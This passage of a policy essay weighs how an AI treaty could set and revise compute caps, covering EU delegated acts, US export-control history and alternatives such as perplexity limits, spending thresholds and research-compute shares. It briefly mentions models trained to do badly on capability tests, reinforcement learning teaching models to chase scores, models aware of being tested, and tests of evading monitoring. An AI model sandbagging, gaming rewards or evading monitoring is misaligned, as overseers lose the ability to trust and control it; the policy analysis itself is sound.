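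The European Commission can already revise the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, to reflect developments such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. It must consult experts from the member states. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. If neither objects, the change becomes law.

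The Commission can also deal with individual models without changing the threshold. It can classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if the model is as capable as those above it or has a similar impact, and a developer above the threshold can argue that its model poses no such risk. This flexibility suits a threshold that triggers extra duties, but it would be dangerous for a cap because every large developer would ask for an exception and rival states would suspect favouritism.

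Negotiators can calculate the effect of a delay in revising the cap. If g is 3, six months of delay raises the capability allowed by a fixed cap as much as a 1.7-fold increase in compute would. Over the two years that aviation standards typically take, the equivalent increase in compute is 9-fold, or 64-fold if g is 8. A treaty with a slow amendment procedure would therefore need to start with a lower cap.

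Under all three procedures, the limit stays where it is until somebody acts, so a deadlock lets AI become more capable. A treaty could instead divide both limits by an agreed factor each year unless governments voted otherwise. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, similarly cut production on a schedule, which its members can tighten without ratifying a new treaty. An automatic schedule for AI could still use the wrong factor. If it assumed a g of 3 and the true figure was 8, the effective limit would rise about sevenfold in two years.

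### How export controls on computers changed

The United States repeatedly raised the limit on computing power in its export rules as ordinary computers got faster. From 1993 it rated computers by their "composite theoretical performance", measured in millions of theoretical operations per second, to decide which exports needed a licence. The limit for countries such as China and Russia rose to 85,000 in January 2001 and 190,000 a year later. Congress originally made the president wait 180 days after announcing each increase, but later shortened the wait to 60.

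In April 2006 the government replaced the measure with adjusted peak performance, which was meant to better predict whether a computer suited problems such as simulating nuclear weapons. Officials multiplied each processor's 64-bit operations per clock cycle by its clock speed and a weight, then added up the results. The weight was 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and 0.3 for others. A non-vector 800-megahertz processor that performed one operation per cycle scored 0.00024 weighted teraflops, so a computer needed 3,125 such processors to reach the limit of 0.75.

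The new measure ignored any processor that could not handle 64-bit numbers. That made sense for nuclear simulations, but AI developers mostly use shorter numbers, so a very fast AI chip could score zero. When the United States restricted exports of AI chips in October 2022, it wrote a separate rule based on how fast a chip could process shorter numbers and exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its AI chips for China with slower connections. DeepSeek trained the base model for R1 on H800s. A year after writing the rule, the government dropped the connection speed test and restricted the A800 and H800 too.

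An AI treaty should therefore let its members change how compute is measured as well as the cap itself. If a new training method relied on operations that the counting standard ignored, lowering the cap would not help. Political pressure would also differ, because exporters welcomed each increase in the old export limits, whereas a compute cap has to go down, so each revision would further restrict the companies it affects.

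### Alternatives to training compute

A replacement for training compute would ideally be known before training, hard to game and possible for a rival government to verify. None of the alternatives does well on all three.

| Measure | Known before training? | How a developer could game it | What foreign inspectors would need | What it could set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, approximately | Leave some compute out of the count | Chip records and samples of the training run | Both limits |
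| Capability tests | No | Avoid testing, or train the model to do badly | The finished model | A threshold for use or release |
| Perplexity | Partly | Improve the model after pre-training instead | The pre-trained model and secret test data | Either limit, but only with another measure |
| Company spending | Yes | Divide the spending among several companies | Reliable accounts | The threshold |
| Share of compute used for research | Yes, as a plan | Label research as something else | Records of every computing job | Neither, but it could slow progress |

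### Capability tests

A limit on capability would never need adjusting for better methods, but developers could not tell before training whether a model would break it.

The measurements are also imprecise. METR rates models by how long the hardest programming tasks they can complete would take a person. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR could not find the upper limit of its abilities. With an interval this wide, a regulator could not have told whether the model exceeded a legal limit of 24 hours.

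Ball and Ramakrishnan add that if dangerous abilities triggered regulation, companies would have a reason not to look for them. An outside tester can reduce this problem. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for risks from automated research, and in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that the company's models of 15 July had already crossed it. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but their disagreement about the threshold shows why a company should not be the only judge of whether it has crossed one. Between rival countries, both governments would have to trust the outside tester with unreleased models.

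Capability tests therefore cannot replace the cap, but they could help governments decide when to lower it. If new models trained with 10^26 FLOP began to score as well as older ones trained with 10^27, the agency would know that the cap had become too high. Governments could also use test scores as the threshold for duties that begin after training, such as a safety case before release.

### OpenAI's perplexity yardstick

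*Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 OpenAI essay by chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, proposes common limits based partly on how well a model predicts data it has not seen. Perplexity measures this, with lower values meaning better predictions. A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. Pachocki reports the logarithm of perplexity, the loss used in scaling laws, measured on OpenAI's internal code.

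GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics at about 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know what they will be. He wants developers to agree not to cross a first limit until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the current method of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

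Perplexity has an advantage over compute because a more efficient pre-training method lowers the loss, so a limit on loss accounts for the improvement without anyone having to estimate g. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who, speaking personally, considers perplexity much better than compute alone because efficiency gains drive so much of the acceleration. Developers can also forecast loss from smaller runs and check it during training, so they could stop before crossing the limit. The forecast is less reliable when the training method is new.

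Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and a pioneer of research on scaling laws, replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes shared measurements but points out that loss does not capture the reinforcement learning that follows pre-training. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, gives the figures he used for OpenAI's models.

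| Model | Pre-training loss | Score on Anthropic's version of the ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140. OpenAI acknowledges in its essay that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases capability without reducing perplexity. thezvi notes that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so a limit on loss would have missed most of the progress in that period.

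Kaplan also considers loss easy to game, according to IT之家. For example, a developer could leave most computer code out of pre-training and train the model on it later. The pre-trained model would then do badly on a test like OpenAI's, but the finished model might program very well.

Kaplan also worries that a limit on loss would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, in which badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals. Anthropic's automated tests found less misaligned behaviour in models with more pre-training, with misalignment scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. This only weakly supports his view because, as Kaplan acknowledges, models' growing awareness of being tested complicates the results.

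Comparing companies would also be difficult. Their models divide text into tokens differently, which changes the average loss per token. Measuring loss per character would remove much of this difference, but the choice of test data would still favour some models. American and Chinese institutes could each contribute secret test material in several languages and run it on the pre-trained model in a secure facility. They would have to measure precisely, since the improvement from GPT-4 to OpenAI's mathematical model was only 0.15. Pachocki adds that nobody knows the lowest achievable loss, and that small improvements will probably matter more as models approach it.

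A limit on pre-training loss could supplement a limit on total compute. A developer that found a much better pre-training method would then reach the loss limit first, while one that relied on reinforcement learning would reach the compute limit first. Neither limit would account for improvements in the efficiency of reinforcement learning. Kaplan would combine several other measures, including benchmarks of the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and auditors based inside companies.

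### Company spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies instead of individual models. In their example, the rules apply to any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. They expect a spending threshold to need updating much less often than a compute threshold, because the leading companies and their budgets change more slowly than models do.

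Measuring spending also avoids some awkward questions about compute. If a training run fails and the developer restarts it from a saved copy, does the lost work count? If a model keeps learning while people use it, does all of that use count as training? If a large model discovers a better design for a smaller one, should the smaller model have the same regulatory status? Each question has several reasonable answers, and Ball and Ramakrishnan expect companies to favour the answers that keep them below a threshold.

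A spending threshold gives regulators early notice because a company knows its budget before training starts. Regulators would need rules for related companies, or a developer could divide its research among subsidiaries to stay under the threshold. Spending would be harder to check abroad. A Chinese company might receive cheap chips or electricity from its government, so the same research might cost much less there than in California.

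The $1 billion spending threshold would cover most companies that could afford a run at Aguirre's cap, which costs about $700 million, but few of those near his threshold, where a run costs $7 million. It would miss more companies over time. If g is 3 and chip prices stay the same, a capability that costs $700 million today would cost about $2.9 million in five years. A small company could then build what only the largest companies can build now, without reaching the spending threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan mainly want to learn about new risks at the frontier, and spending is a good indicator of which companies work there. It is a poor basis for a cap, because limiting a company's budget would also restrict its safety research and would not ban any particular model.

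### The share of compute used for research

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would slow AI by limiting how much of a company's compute goes into making models more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how this could work. A company logs every job its chips run, converts the time into a common unit and classifies the job. Capabilities research includes training more capable models, testing new algorithms, preparing data and running AI agents that help with any of these. The company then publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 other projects chosen at random. An outside auditor checks what it publishes. In one example, the share of compute used for capabilities research falls from 66 to 20 per cent.

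*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), an earlier proposal from the same group, suggests that a company might have to use at least 70 per cent of its compute to serve customers and at least 25 per cent for safety research, which would leave at most 5 per cent for everything else. Companies would have to publish almost all the code and results from the safety share, to discourage them from disguising capabilities research as safety work. The government would measure capabilities and adjust the percentages if progress was still too fast.

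A fixed percentage would also become a weaker limit over time, because companies keep buying chips. If a company's total compute grew 2.5-fold a year, 5 per cent of it would exceed 66 per cent of the original total in less than three years. Governments would have to keep reducing the percentage or limit the absolute amount.

The most obvious ways to cheat are to mislabel research and to use someone else's chips. Dean and Larsen accept that a determined cheat could defeat their basic method, but think extra measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent. If that means 6 per cent of total compute, a company with a 5 per cent research allowance could more than double its research unnoticed. Rivals would also find it harder to verify each other's compliance than under a compute cap, because inspectors would have to know the purpose of each job as well as its size, and the records would reveal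 what a company was working on.

This kind of limit could not set a cap or threshold for an individual model, because a company with enough chips could train a very large one within its allowance. But it could reduce g, which would give governments more time between revisions of the compute limits.

### Waiting periods and limits on risk

Requiring companies to wait before using a new model for AI research would slow the cycle in which each model helps to build the next. Lifland and colleagues suggest a wait of at least nine months after training finishes. METR found that the models behind Anthropic's recent acceleration included three that finished training between July and October 2026. Under a nine-month wait, Anthropic could not have used any of them for research by October. Under Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days, it could have used the July model by then but not the newest one.

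A fixed wait is easy to measure and doesn't need adjusting as methods improve. But as models get better, more progress can be made in each cycle, and a foreign inspector would have to know what people and agents inside a company were using each model for. Companies can also delay voluntarily. Amodei said that Anthropic had postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

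Lifland and colleagues would ideally limit risk directly, with independent assessors estimating how likely each company is to cause a catastrophe. This limit would stay meaningful however methods changed, and it would reward companies for choosing safer but less efficient designs. Their example is a ceiling of 1 per cent existential risk per month, which would allow a company to expose the world to up to about an 11 per cent chance of disaster over a year. They admit that the estimates would be subjective and open to government malice or incompetence. American and Chinese assessors would find it even harder to agree on a figure when a higher estimate could force one country's leading company to stop.
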